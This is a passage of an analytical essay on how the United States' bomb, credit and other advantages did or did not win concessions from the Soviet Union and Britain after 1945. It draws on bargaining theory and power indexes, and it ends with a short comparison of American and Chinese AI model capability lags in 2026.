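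James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, hoped the bomb would obtain more from the Soviet Union when the victorious powers' foreign ministers met in London that September. Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes was counting on having the bomb in his pocket. According to minutes published by the U.S. State Department (1945), Byrnes said that just before leaving he had begged Stimson not to recommend that Truman hold international talks on the bomb. His only threat in London was a joke at a reception. Molotov asked whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and Byrnes answered that he would pull it out if Molotov did not stop stalling.

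The Americans and British wanted the pro-Soviet governments of Romania and Bulgaria to bring in more of the opposition, and refused to discuss peace treaties with them until they did. Molotov consulted Stalin by cable every day, and *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) quotes the cables from Stalin's archive. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to "make no concessions to the Allies on Rumania", and the next day he added that the Soviet side should not fear a failed conference. By the end of the month Molotov was willing to make a deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or the occupation of Japan, but Stalin wanted "complete adamancy" even if they offered something. The meeting broke up in early October without a communiqué.

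Pechatnov thinks Stalin was especially tough because he saw toughness as the best way to reduce the value of the American bomb. This is plausible, and the cables Pechatnov quotes from the London meeting show that Stalin made no concessions, but none of them mentions the bomb. Stalin had enough reason to hold on to Romania apart from the bomb, because his army was already there and Germany had attacked through the country in 1941.

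The two sides settled in Moscow that December. Romania and Bulgaria were each to add two opposition politicians to their governments, and the Soviet Union received a seat on an advisory council in Tokyo. Neither change threatened Soviet control of Romania and Bulgaria or American control of Japan. Stalin made a more useful concession in a straight exchange. In November he accepted Truman's proposal that American and Soviet troops leave Czechoslovakia at the same time, and both armies left within weeks.

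### Iran, 1946

Britain and the Soviet Union had occupied Iran during the war and promised to leave within six months of its end. British troops met the deadline of 2 March 1946. Soviet troops stayed in the north, where Moscow was supporting separatist governments and wanted an oil concession. The United States protested on 6 March and backed Iran's complaint in the UN Security Council. The Soviet government announced in late March that it would withdraw its troops, and they had left by early May.

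The Soviet withdrawal from Iran was the closest Stalin came in these years to retreating under American pressure. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no such message in the archives. Meanwhile, Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, gave Stalin a reason to leave. In early April, Qavam agreed to a joint oil company in which the Soviet Union would own 51 per cent. Only a new parliament could approve the agreement, and Iranian law did not allow an election while foreign troops were in the country.

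Without any pressure, the Soviet Union would probably have stayed in northern Iran until it was sure of the oil. It left because Qavam, the Iranian prime minister, seemed to have promised the oil and because the dispute at the United Nations was embarrassing. American support mattered, since Iran could hardly have sustained its complaint there alone. Stalin may have considered the bomb, but his decision can be explained without it. The Soviet Union ultimately gained nothing, as the Iranian army retook the north in December 1946 and the new parliament rejected the oil agreement by a huge majority in October 1947.

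### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to help set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, as long as it answered to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan on 14 June 1946. The text is in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with powers that no international body had ever had:

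- It would find out where the world's uranium and thorium were and bring them under its control.
- It would manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and own the material.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise cheating.
- It would license and inspect less dangerous work, such as research reactors.

Baruch also wanted punishment to be certain for violations such as owning a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and he wanted no country to be able to use its veto to protect a violator. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a finished plant might need twelve months or less to build a bomb, while one starting from nothing might need several years.

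Five days later, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as the American ambassador Smith (1946) reported from the Moscow newspapers. The two governments wanted to take similar steps in a different order.

| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First | A treaty creates the Authority and ends the veto on punishments | A treaty bans making and using atomic weapons |
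| Next | The Authority surveys uranium and takes over mines and plants, in stages | Within three months, countries destroy the bombs they have |
| Later | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its remaining knowledge | Countries pass their own laws against violations, and a committee studies further controls |

Each side's proposed order of steps was dangerous for the other if the process stopped halfway. If it had stopped after the second step in the American order, foreign inspectors would have known where the Soviet mines and factories were, which would have been very useful to American bomber crews. The Authority would have controlled the Soviet bomb project, and the United States would still have had its bombs. If the process had stopped after the second step in the Soviet order, the United States would have had no bombs, nobody would have inspected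 the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army would still have been in central Europe.

Giving up its bombs was somewhat less risky for the United States than it looked, because it would have kept its reactors, its engineers and what they had learned, and could have built new bombs sooner than the Soviet Union could build its first. Truman still refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch told the commission that a country would need "more than words to reassure it" before giving up a winning weapon.

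The American position on the veto is harder to defend. If the Authority had caught a great power building bombs, a vote to punish it would have meant little unless other countries were ready to fight, and they could have fought without a vote. But Moscow would have lost a lot by giving up the veto, because it expected to be outvoted on everything from inspections to where to put power stations.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, which effectively ended the plan.

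Soviet negotiators moved a little before the vote. According to *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway's Wilson Center essay on documents from Stalin's papers, a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, complained to Molotov in October that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject inspection altogether. In November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking them on this point and suggested that they propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed. He conceded the principle of inspection to win a public argument, but in a form that probably let him keep his veto.

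A better American offer might not have worked either. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and Stalin had ordered the crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke. Stimson had hoped that a direct approach to Moscow would make agreement possible. Washington never tried one, so nobody can prove him wrong. But it would have had to persuade Stalin to remain without the bomb while the Americans had it, if only for a few years, and the American monopoly was his main reason to refuse.

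### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals from western Germany to the American, British and French sectors of Berlin. Stalin wanted the three governments to withdraw the new West German currency from the city and, if possible, to give up their plan for a West German state. The three governments decided to supply the more than two million people in their sectors by air.

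In July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in these years, though these aircraft had not been modified to drop atomic bombs. The deployment signaled that the United States might defend Western Europe with atomic weapons. Truman attached no demand to it and made no explicit threat.

The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, ten months after the bombers arrived. That delay suggests that the bombers did not frighten Stalin into giving up. By then the airlift had succeeded. Planners had estimated that West Berlin needed at least 4,500 tons of supplies a day, and by April aircraft were bringing in nearly 8,000. The Western powers had also stopped sending coal and steel to the Soviet zone, which hurt its industry. Stalin dropped his demand over the currency and settled for another meeting of foreign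 ministers, which achieved little. The West German state was also founded that May.

The bombers may have done more to protect the airlift. Soviet pilots flew close to the transport aircraft but did not try to shoot them down, and Soviet troops did not enter West Berlin, where they could have overwhelmed the small Western garrisons in a day or two. But either action would probably have started a war with the United States, and Stalin had good reasons to avoid even one without atomic bombs.

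Holloway concludes from Soviet sources that the bomb made Stalin more careful to avoid war but less willing to compromise. Stalin feared that the Americans would use the bomb to pressure him, and he answered with what he called "tenacity and steadfastness", because compromise might look like weakness and invite more demands. This conclusion fits all four episodes. If it is right, the bomb probably made some Soviet concessions harder to get.

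### Do nuclear threats usually work?

Four episodes are a small sample, so it helps to look at whether nuclear weapons have won concessions for other countries. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which a government demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

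Countries with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time and countries without them 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, as the United States did until 1949, the success rate was 16 per cent. Nuclear powers still did no better after Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for differences in military strength, what was at stake and the two countries' history of conflict. Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons: nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing things, using them would bring enormous political harm to the user, and a country that wants a concession rarely has enough at stake to accept that harm.

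The study's lists of threats by nuclear powers include no American threat of any kind against the Soviet Union before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so they are not evidence of how Stalin would have responded to an ultimatum. They do suggest that American leaders did not find their atomic monopoly easy to use, since they apparently never tried the most direct way of using it.

In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) reply that most of these cases had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They find that only six of the fifty or so threats by nuclear powers in the data involved a nuclear threat. Their own list has ten nuclear threats since 1945 that demanded a change, and they count three as plausible successes: Japan in 1945, Cuba in 1962 and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. They leave out Berlin in 1948 because they consider it an attempt at deterrence.

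Their main objection is that a government that knows its opponent has the bomb can give way early, before anyone makes a threat. The disputes that become crises therefore tend to involve the governments that care most, and even a powerful threat may fail against them. Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help most when the threat comes as a surprise. The bomb surprised Japan in 1945, but it could not have surprised Stalin, who had known about the American project from his spies and had been planning around the bomb since Hiroshima.

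Stronger countries may also ask for more. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of what is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent. If half of the demands in each group succeed, the strong states gain three times as much on average despite having the same success rate. Kyle Beardsley makes a similar criticism of Sechser and Fuhrmann in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020).

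That criticism has some force for 1945 and 1946, when the Americans were asking for a great deal. They wanted a say in who governed countries that the Soviet army had just conquered, and they wanted Stalin to put his atomic programme under foreign control. Stalin might have granted smaller requests. But if the bomb had won concessions without threats, there should be some sign of them. Downes and Glaser argue that concessions worth a nuclear threat would be large enough to notice, and they know of none. In Stalin's case, the possible examples are a postponed election in Bulgaria and perhaps the Soviet withdrawal from Iran.

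### The six-billion-dollar request

On 3 January 1945 the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, asked the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, for $6 billion of credit over 30 years at 2½ per cent interest. Stettinius (1945), in *The Secretary of State to the President*, passed the request on to Roosevelt with Harriman's comments. Harriman found the terms unreasonable and thought the Russians were starting the bargaining by asking for "twice as much for half the price", but he favoured lending. He wanted the Soviet Union to understand that American help with reconstruction would depend on its "behavior in international matters", and he wanted the American government to keep control of the money as it was spent.

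American officials disagreed on how much to offer. Harriman had suggested a much smaller first loan a year earlier (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State*, 1944), while U.S. State Department papers describe a Treasury idea to lend more than Molotov requested.

| | Proposal | Amount | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1944 | Harriman's outline of a first loan | about $500 million | 2–3% |
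| January 1945 | Soviet request | $6 billion | 2½% |
| Early 1945 | Treasury idea | $6 billion, or even $10 billion | about 2% |
| Early 1945 | State Department and Harriman | $500 million, rising to perhaps $1 billion | no figure |
| August 1945 | Soviet request to the Export-Import Bank | $1 billion | no figure |

*Sources: Harriman; Stettinius; U.S. State Department.*

Repayment was a problem because Soviet exports to the United States had been tiny, so the Soviet Union would have had to pay largely in gold. A State Department memorandum estimated that Soviet gold production could support a loan of $3 billion at 4 per cent over 20 years, or $6 billion at 2 per cent over 40. Either would cost about $220 million a year. On the terms Molotov proposed, equal yearly payments would have been about $287 million, 30 per cent more.

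In August 1945 the Soviet Union asked for the smaller loan of $1 billion. American officials later said that they had mislaid the request, and they did not reply until February 1946. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé of the Soviet Union (Orekhov)* (1946) proposed to discuss the loan together with many other matters, including compensation for American property, free navigation on international rivers, copyright, civil aviation and the Lend-Lease settlement. The most important was a common policy for helping the countries of liberated Europe solve their economic problems "by democratic means". The two governments exchanged more notes, but the Soviet Union never got the loan. It had separately asked in August 1945 for $400 million of credit for goods left over from Lend-Lease, and that October it received credit for some of them.

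If the Americans meant the loan as leverage, they used it poorly. A borrower has reason to make concessions only if it expects to get the money, and after a year of silence Stalin had little reason to expect it. The Americans were also asking a great deal in return for $1 billion, a sixth of what the Soviets had first requested. Britain had received nearly four times as much for promises about trade and currency, which mattered less to its government than Eastern Europe did to Stalin.

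### How much was the loan worth to Stalin?

A rough calculation suggests that even the full $6 billion would have speeded Soviet recovery by only a few months:

1. The United States produced $223 billion of output in 1945, or 1,474 billion in Harrison's international dollars. One dollar of that year was therefore worth about 6.6 international dollars.
2. At that rate $6 billion comes to about 40 billion international dollars, or 12 per cent of Soviet output in 1945.
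3. If the whole sum had gone into extra machinery and buildings earning 20 per cent a year, Soviet output would have ended up a little over 2 per cent higher.
4. Soviet output grew by nearly 8 per cent a year between 1945 and 1950 without the loan, so 2 per cent was between three and four months' growth.

The 20 per cent return is the one DeLong and Eichengreen assumed for Marshall aid. The real benefit might have been larger, because American factories made machines that Soviet factories could not, and one missing machine can hold up a whole plant. The calculation also ignores the cost of repayment, which would reduce the benefit.

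After a drought in 1946, famine killed perhaps a million or more Soviet citizens, and American grain could have saved many of them. The Soviet government kept exporting grain during the famine, although Harriman had assumed that Stalin and his associates wanted above all to give Russians a better physical life. A British government that did this would soon have fallen, which is one reason offers of American economic aid influenced London much more than Moscow.

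Stalin had sources of equipment other than American credit. His officials were dismantling factories in eastern Germany and Manchuria, and at Yalta he had claimed $10 billion in reparations from Germany. He could take these without American approval of how he governed Poland.

### Bretton Woods and the Marshall Plan

The Soviet delegation signed the Bretton Woods agreement in July 1944, after obtaining the third-largest quota in the International Monetary Fund, $1.2 billion. But the Soviet government did not join by the deadline at the end of 1945. The Americans still wanted it to join. In their note of February 1946, they invited it to send observers to the first meetings and offered to support an extension for countries that had missed the deadline.

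Some Soviet finance and trade officials had favoured joining the Fund, partly because they hoped it would make an American loan easier to get. The Foreign Ministry argued at the end of December that joining without a loan might look like weakness under American pressure. Withholding credit may therefore have helped to keep the Soviet Union out of an institution that Washington wanted it to join. The Fund also had less to offer Moscow than it had to offer London, because a government that ran all its foreign trade needed little help to keep its exchange rate stable. Membership would also have required the Soviet Union to report its gold reserves, which Stalin kept secret.

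The Marshall Plan gave Stalin another chance at American money. Molotov came to Paris in late June 1947 with a large team of advisers, which suggests that Moscow had not yet decided to refuse. He proposed that each country list its own needs and send the list to Washington. The British and French insisted on a joint programme, which would require every government to show the others its economic plans. Molotov walked out on 2 July. Poland and Czechoslovakia were still interested, and the Czechoslovak government had already agreed to attend the next conference, but Stalin made both refuse.

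Many American officials were relieved when Stalin refused, because they doubted that Congress would pay for a plan that included the Soviet Union. Some had expected the conditions to keep it out. Since Washington was not trying very hard to get Stalin to accept, his refusal is weak evidence that aid could not have moved him. Czechoslovakia is better evidence of how little influence American money had on a country that the Soviet Union could threaten directly. Its government wanted the dollars and might have done a good deal to get them, but it had to give them up within days once Stalin objected.

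### Deterring and compelling

To deter a government is to stop it from doing something by threatening it, and to compel it is to use a threat to make it do something it otherwise would not. Stalin was anxious not to look weak, so an American threat meant to deter him was much easier to obey than one meant to compel him. If he decided not to invade West Germany, nobody could tell whether he had been afraid or had never meant to. But everyone would have seen him back down if he had let non-Communists take over in Romania after an American warning.

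The evidence for deterrence is better, though it is mostly indirect. Holloway finds that the bomb encouraged caution in Moscow and gave Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. By 1950 military planners on both sides expected that a Soviet invasion would succeed at first, that atomic bombing would not defeat the Soviet Union, and that a long war would follow. Stalin would then have faced the much larger American economy only a few years after a ruinous war. American industry and Soviet exhaustion may have deterred him as much as the bomb did.

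There may also have been no attack to deter. No one has found evidence that Stalin decided to invade Western Europe and then changed his mind because of the bomb. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) allow that nuclear weapons may deter attacks even though they do not help win concessions, but their data cover only demands for change, not deterrence.

The end of the monopoly offers a partial test of whether it had been holding Stalin back. He seemed to become bolder after the Soviet test of August 1949, but the bomb may not have been the reason. That September the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung, the ruler of North Korea, not to attack the South, and in January 1950 Stalin let him know that he was willing to help. Holloway points out, however, that the Soviet Union had only just produced enough plutonium for its third bomb. That spring Stalin explained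 to Kim that the Chinese Communists, who had won their civil war, could now give more attention to Korea. The United States still had hundreds of bombs to the Soviet Union's handful, and they did not stop Stalin from backing an invasion of a country that Washington had not promised to defend.

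## Which advantages gave leverage, and why?

New credit gave the United States more leverage than anything else it had in 1945. Its leads in gold and atomic bombs were larger than its lead in output, but neither gained it as much as credit did. A simple model of bargaining helps explain why, and why even a very large advantage can gain a country nothing.

### Dividing 100

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two rational bargainers would divide a gain. In its simplest form, each side gets its outside option plus half of what agreement adds. If *T* is the total to be divided, *a* is the lender's outside option and *b* is the borrower's, then:

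*lender's share = a + (T − a − b) ÷ 2*

Suppose that a loan would bring the lender and the borrower benefits worth 100 between them.

| | Total | Lender's outside option | Borrower's outside option | Agreement adds | Lender gets | Borrower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower has nowhere else to go | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Borrower can find 30 elsewhere | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
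| Lender is 1,000 richer | 1,100 | 1,040 | 0 | 60 | 1,070 | 30 |

Nash's rule picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. In the top row each side gains 30, so the product is 900. If they split the 100 into 60 and 40 instead, the gains would be 20 and 40, and the product would be 800.

In the bottom row the lender has an extra 1,000 whether or not the two sides agree, and the borrower still gets 30. Much of what the United States had in 1945 was similar, since it would have kept its steel mills and gold even if Britain had refused the loan. An advantage affects the division only if it changes an outside option or what the two sides can gain by agreeing.

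Economists have since found that the result depends on what "outside option" means. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a model in which two sides take turns making offers and either can walk away. If both are equally patient and offers follow each other quickly, they divide 100 almost equally. A lender who could get 40 by leaving gains nothing from that option, because the borrower knows the lender would rather stay and take about 50. If leaving were worth 60, the lender's share would rise to 60.

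Nash's rule still fits if the talks may collapse for reasons neither side controls, or if the 40 and the 0 are what each side receives while the talks go on. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, calls what a bargainer receives during a disagreement an *inside* option. The idea fits Britain's problem in the autumn of 1945 quite well, because Lend-Lease had ended and Britain lost reserves each month it went without a loan, while Washington could wait fairly comfortably.

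### Patience and threats

Patience can matter as much as alternatives. In the alternating-offers model, each side's share depends on the two sides' discount rates, which measure how much less a deal is worth to each if it comes a year later. With no outside options, the lender's share is the borrower's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the lender's rate is 5 per cent and the borrower's is 15, the lender gets 15 ÷ 20, or three quarters.

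Muthoo argues that poverty usually makes a bargainer impatient, which helps rich countries in trade talks. But the richer side can be in a hurry too, as the United States was in the winter of 1947 to get food to France and Italy.

A negotiator can also gain by being unable to give way. Muthoo gives the example of a government that makes public promises before trade talks, so that breaking them would be damaging. Congress's real reluctance to pay made American negotiators' warnings to the British and the Dutch believable.

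The model can also include threats to do harm. Suppose that, if the talks fail, the stronger side threatens to do damage *D* to the other at a cost *C* to itself, and that both sides put the chance of its doing so at *p*. Under Nash's rule, the threat increases its share by:

*p × (D − C) ÷ 2*

A threat that would do 60 in damage and cost 20 to carry out is worth 20 if it is certain to be carried out, and 2 if the chance is one in ten. If carrying it out would cost as much as the damage it did, the threat is worth nothing.

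This explains much of the difficulty in using the bomb as leverage. It could do enormous damage, but using it over the composition of the Romanian government would also have badly harmed the United States' own interests, so *p* was close to zero. As Binmore and colleagues note, an opponent can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" if carrying it out would not be in the threatener's interest. After a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, *p* would have been much higher, so the bomb was better suited to deterrence than to obtaining concessions.

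### Hirschman on dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman applied similar reasoning to trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He described two ways trade makes a country powerful. The *supply effect* is the strength it gains from the goods it obtains, such as materials for weapons. The *influence effect* is the power it gains over trading partners that would suffer if it stopped trading with them.

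Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's, so stopping it would have done severe harm to Bulgaria but little to Germany. A country has more of this influence when its partner gains more from the trade and would find it slower and more painful to switch to other buyers and suppliers. Hirschman thought such power could arise from ordinary trade without anyone planning it.

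Size alone is therefore a poor guide to influence. The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data. The Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports their finding that the United States today has less power over its trading partners than the size of its economy would suggest, and that China has more.

Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, objects that dependence is not enough. Take the loan in which the lender gets 70 and the borrower 30. The lender has already used the borrower's weak position to get such good terms. If it now also wants the borrower to abolish a tariff, it has to offer something in return, such as a lower interest rate:

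- If abolishing the tariff is worth 10 to the lender and costs the borrower 6, a rate cut worth 8 leaves each side better off by 2.
- If abolishing it costs the borrower 15, the lender would have to give up more than the change is worth. However dependent the borrower is, there is no deal.

So a lender must give something in return for a political concession, and it gets one only if the concession benefits the lender more than it harms the other side. Wagner even concludes that a large country that sets its tariffs to get the best possible economic terms has no influence left for political purposes.

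The British loan fits Wagner's argument, since the subsidy in it helped to pay for British promises on trade and payments. The argument also explains why the same American money produced a payments union in Europe but no customs union, and why Stalin would not have given up Poland for it. Wagner's model leaves out a lot, since it has only two governments and each knows exactly what the other wants. He expects dependence to matter even less with more than two governments, because they can form other coalitions.

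In a 1978 article, Hirschman criticised his earlier work for overlooking how the weaker country might respond. A small country that depends on a large one thinks constantly about its dependence and works to escape it, while the large country has other concerns. The Dutch foreign minister and his ambassador, for example, gave American policy on Indonesia far more attention than most members of Congress did.

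### Which advantages met the conditions?

Four conditions for leverage follow from Hirschman and the bargaining model. The other side must need what the holder has and be unable to get it elsewhere. The holder must be able to divide it and to withhold it without much harm to itself, and the other side must believe that the holder will withhold it.

| American advantage | Did others need it? | Was it hard to replace? | Could Washington divide it and withhold it cheaply? | Would others believe the threat? |
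|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | **No.** Americans used most of it at home | **Partly.** Two thirds of world output was elsewhere | **No.** Producing less would have hurt Americans first | **No.** Nobody expected it |
| Industrial goods | **Yes.** Europe needed machinery and coal | **Mostly.** Other suppliers had sold out or had long waiting lists | **Partly.** It could refuse single orders, but its firms wanted the sales | **Partly.** More for machines than for coal in winter |
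| Gold | **Partly.** Dollars were nearly as good | **Partly.** Others held about 40 per cent of the world's gold | **Yes.** It earned nothing in the vault | **Yes.** Keeping it required no action |
| New credit | **Yes** in London and Paris, **less** in Moscow | **Yes.** Canada, the next lender, offered less than a quarter as much | **Yes.** It paid in instalments | **Mostly.** Less where Communists might benefit |
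| Conventional forces | **Yes** in Western Europe | **Yes.** Nobody else could balance the Soviet army | **Partly.** It could deny one country weapons, but leaving Europe would have endangered them all | **Partly.** Yes for weapons, no for leaving |
| Atomic bomb, against the Soviet Union | **Partly.** Stalin needed to avoid an attack, but there were few bombs before 1949 | **Partly.** He could build his own within years | **No.** Even one bomb would have started a war | **Rarely.** Perhaps after an invasion |

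Adding up these scores would be a mistake, because an advantage that fails even one condition may give no leverage. The United States lost little by withholding gold, but a government that could borrow dollars did not need America's gold. Industrial goods come closest to new credit, and the two are hard to separate because governments wanted credit mainly to buy those goods. Credit was easier to use as leverage because a single decision in Washington could affect everything a country hoped to buy, and officials did not have to stop individual shipments of wheat.

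Because we know how the negotiations ended, we could easily choose scores that fit. A fairer test is whether the same advantage gave less leverage when a condition no longer held. This happened with new credit in two cases. It could not keep the pound convertible once Britain had spent much of its loan, and it had little effect on the Dutch while most of their aid looked safe.

We also cannot tell from the table why one request succeeded and another failed in the same year. New credit met all four conditions in Britain in 1945, yet it did not end imperial preference. Explaining the difference requires Wagner's point about what must be given in exchange for a concession.

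### What output paid for

High output gave the United States little direct leverage, but it made the other advantages easier to afford. The $3.75 billion loan to Britain was 1.7 per cent of American output in 1945. At common prices, the same sum would have been about 7 per cent of Soviet output, and the Soviet Union was short of food and housing. High output also let the United States build a navy, an air force and an atomic industry while supplying its allies.

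But a large economy was neither necessary nor sufficient for lending. Canada had a small one and still arranged $1.6 billion of post-war credits, well over a tenth of its yearly output. It could do so because it had goods to spare and a government willing to sell them abroad on credit. The political economist Susan Strange likewise treated credit as a separate source of power. In a passage quoted by Gwynn in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, she lists control over security, production, credit, and "knowledge, beliefs and ideas". Whoever controls these, she argued, can shape the rules others have to operate under, as the United States did at Bretton Woods.

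### Would an index of power have predicted who conceded?

Political scientists have often tried to combine a country's resources into one number. The best-known attempt is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which J. David Singer created in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, a large collection of data on conflicts. According to Wikipedia's *Composite Index of National Capability*, it averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A country with a tenth of the world total in all six would score 0.10.

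The index gives a lot of weight to sheer size. NDU Press' *Contemporary GPC Dynamics Matrix 2025* gives 1980 scores of 0.17 for the Soviet Union, 0.13 for the United States and 0.12 for China. The Soviet Union ranked first, although the same source puts its GDP at less than a quarter of America's. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) argues that scholars measuring power exaggerated Soviet strength for more than forty years and failed to foresee the Soviet collapse.

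In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per head. A large, poor country has to spend most of what it produces on feeding and policing its own people, so it has less to use abroad. Multiplying by GDP per head roughly allows for this. If two countries have equal output and one has twice the people, the more populous one scores half as much.

The table compares the three main powers in 1945 by both methods. The CINC row is a simplified version that averages each country's share of the three powers' combined population, steel production and military personnel.

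| | United States | Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, millions | 140 | 49 | 170 |
| Steel, millions of tons | 72 | 12 | 12 |
| Military personnel, millions | 11.4 | 5.1 | 12.1 |
| Output (US = 100) | 100 | 22 | 23 |
| Simplified CINC (US = 100) | 100 | 29 | 66 |
| Output × output per head (US = 100) | 100 | 14 | 4 |

*Calculated from Harrison's figures for output and military personnel and approximate totals for population and steel.*

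If weaker countries concede more, Beckley's measure puts Britain and the Soviet Union in the wrong order. By that measure the United States was 7 times as powerful as Britain and 22 times as powerful as the Soviet Union, yet Britain made the larger concessions. Judging by output alone, Britain and the Soviet Union should have conceded about equally. The simplified CINC puts them in the right order, but for a doubtful reason. It ranks the Soviet Union well above Britain because the Soviet Union had more people and soldiers. Soldiers helped Stalin keep Romania, but they do not explain why Britain needed a loan so much more than the Soviet Union did.

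Beckley designed his measure mainly to explain wars and international disputes, and it might have done better if the war planners imagined in 1949 had taken place. Other indexes try to add what CINC omits. A paper from the Korbel School describes one that counts nuclear weapons, using the logarithm of their number so that going from 10 bombs to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The index divides the period since 1816 into six parts and weights its components differently in each. That may fit history better, but someone has to decide what power consists of in each period.

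Lind (2024) uses such measures for a more modest purpose, to find how strong a country must be to count as a great power, which she notes scholars leave unstated when they argue about the rise and fall of great powers. Comparing total resources is a sensible way to do that. Predicting concessions is harder, because any index gives one number for each pair of countries. Britain was equally weak when it accepted a deadline for convertibility and when it refused a limit on repaying its old sterling debts, so no change in the index's weights could explain both outcomes.

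### Did restraint obtain more than pressure?

The political scientist John Ikenberry offers an explanation for consent other than the American payments and coercion described so far. *After victory* (2001) compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and the one after the Cold War, and argues that the kind of order a winner can build depends on its ability to make commitments and restrain its own power.

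The advantage a country gains by winning a war usually shrinks, so the country has reason to secure a favourable order while it can. Weaker countries fear that it will dominate or abandon them later. If it accepts rules that bind it too, they have less to fear and more reason to join. *After Victory* gives special weight to America's open political system and to multilateral institutions, which made American promises easier to trust.

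The bargaining model can include this fear. Suppose the total is 100, the strong country's outside option is 40 and the weak country's is 20. Nash's rule gives them 60 and 40. But if the weak country expects the strong one to take back 25 later, agreement is worth only 15 to it, less than its outside option, so it refuses. The strong country then gets only its outside option of 40. It would get 60 under a rule that reliably stopped it from taking anything back, so in this example restraint makes it better off.

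Several American choices fit Ikenberry's account. Washington let the recipients of Marshall aid propose how to divide it, and accepted a payments union whose members could discriminate against American goods. The North Atlantic Treaty gave Western Europeans a formal American military commitment, which they had wanted. But the restraint was often limited. At Bretton Woods the United States took the largest share of the votes, and the rules bound Britain's exchange rate more tightly than they bound American lending.

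The rules are also hard to separate from the money that came with them, because the payments union needed American capital to start. But the union suited its members, who kept removing trade quotas after Marshall aid ended.

European cooperation with Washington mostly held up as Europe recovered, which suggests that pressure was not the whole explanation. Shared rules could explain this, but Europe's lasting fear of the Soviet Union could explain it equally well. The end of the Cold War provided a partial test. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry points out that many scholars expected America's alliances to lose influence once the Soviet threat had gone, and that this did not happen. He credits institutions that bind their members.

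That is good evidence about why the post-war order lasted, but weaker evidence about how the United States obtained particular concessions in the 1940s. Roland (2003), reviewing Ikenberry's book, writes that institutions made American power "as durable and acceptable as it is today". But a government that found American power acceptable in general could still have conceded a particular point only because it needed the next instalment of a loan.

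## How large are the leads in AI, and how large might they become?

At the start of December 2026, the best publicly available Chinese AI model was about three months behind the best American ones. The leading American companies were probably closer than that to one another. The American lead in computing and investment was much larger. Whether that lead produces a larger one in models depends mostly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and on whether rivals get the same help from it.

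### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most leading American models are *closed*, meaning customers can use them only through the company's service. Nearly all leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, so anyone can download their *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training, and run the models on their own computers. Researchers therefore often estimate the Chinese lag by comparing open-weight with closed models.

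Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot:

1. Kimi scored 337 on the Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. It was the highest score of any open-weight model.
2. The first closed model available to the public with at least that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.
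3. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days later. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

By then Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 368. Moonshot had also offered Kimi through its own service since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and on that date the lag was 52 days. The lag for this one model on one index was therefore 52, 64 or 93 days, depending on the date used.

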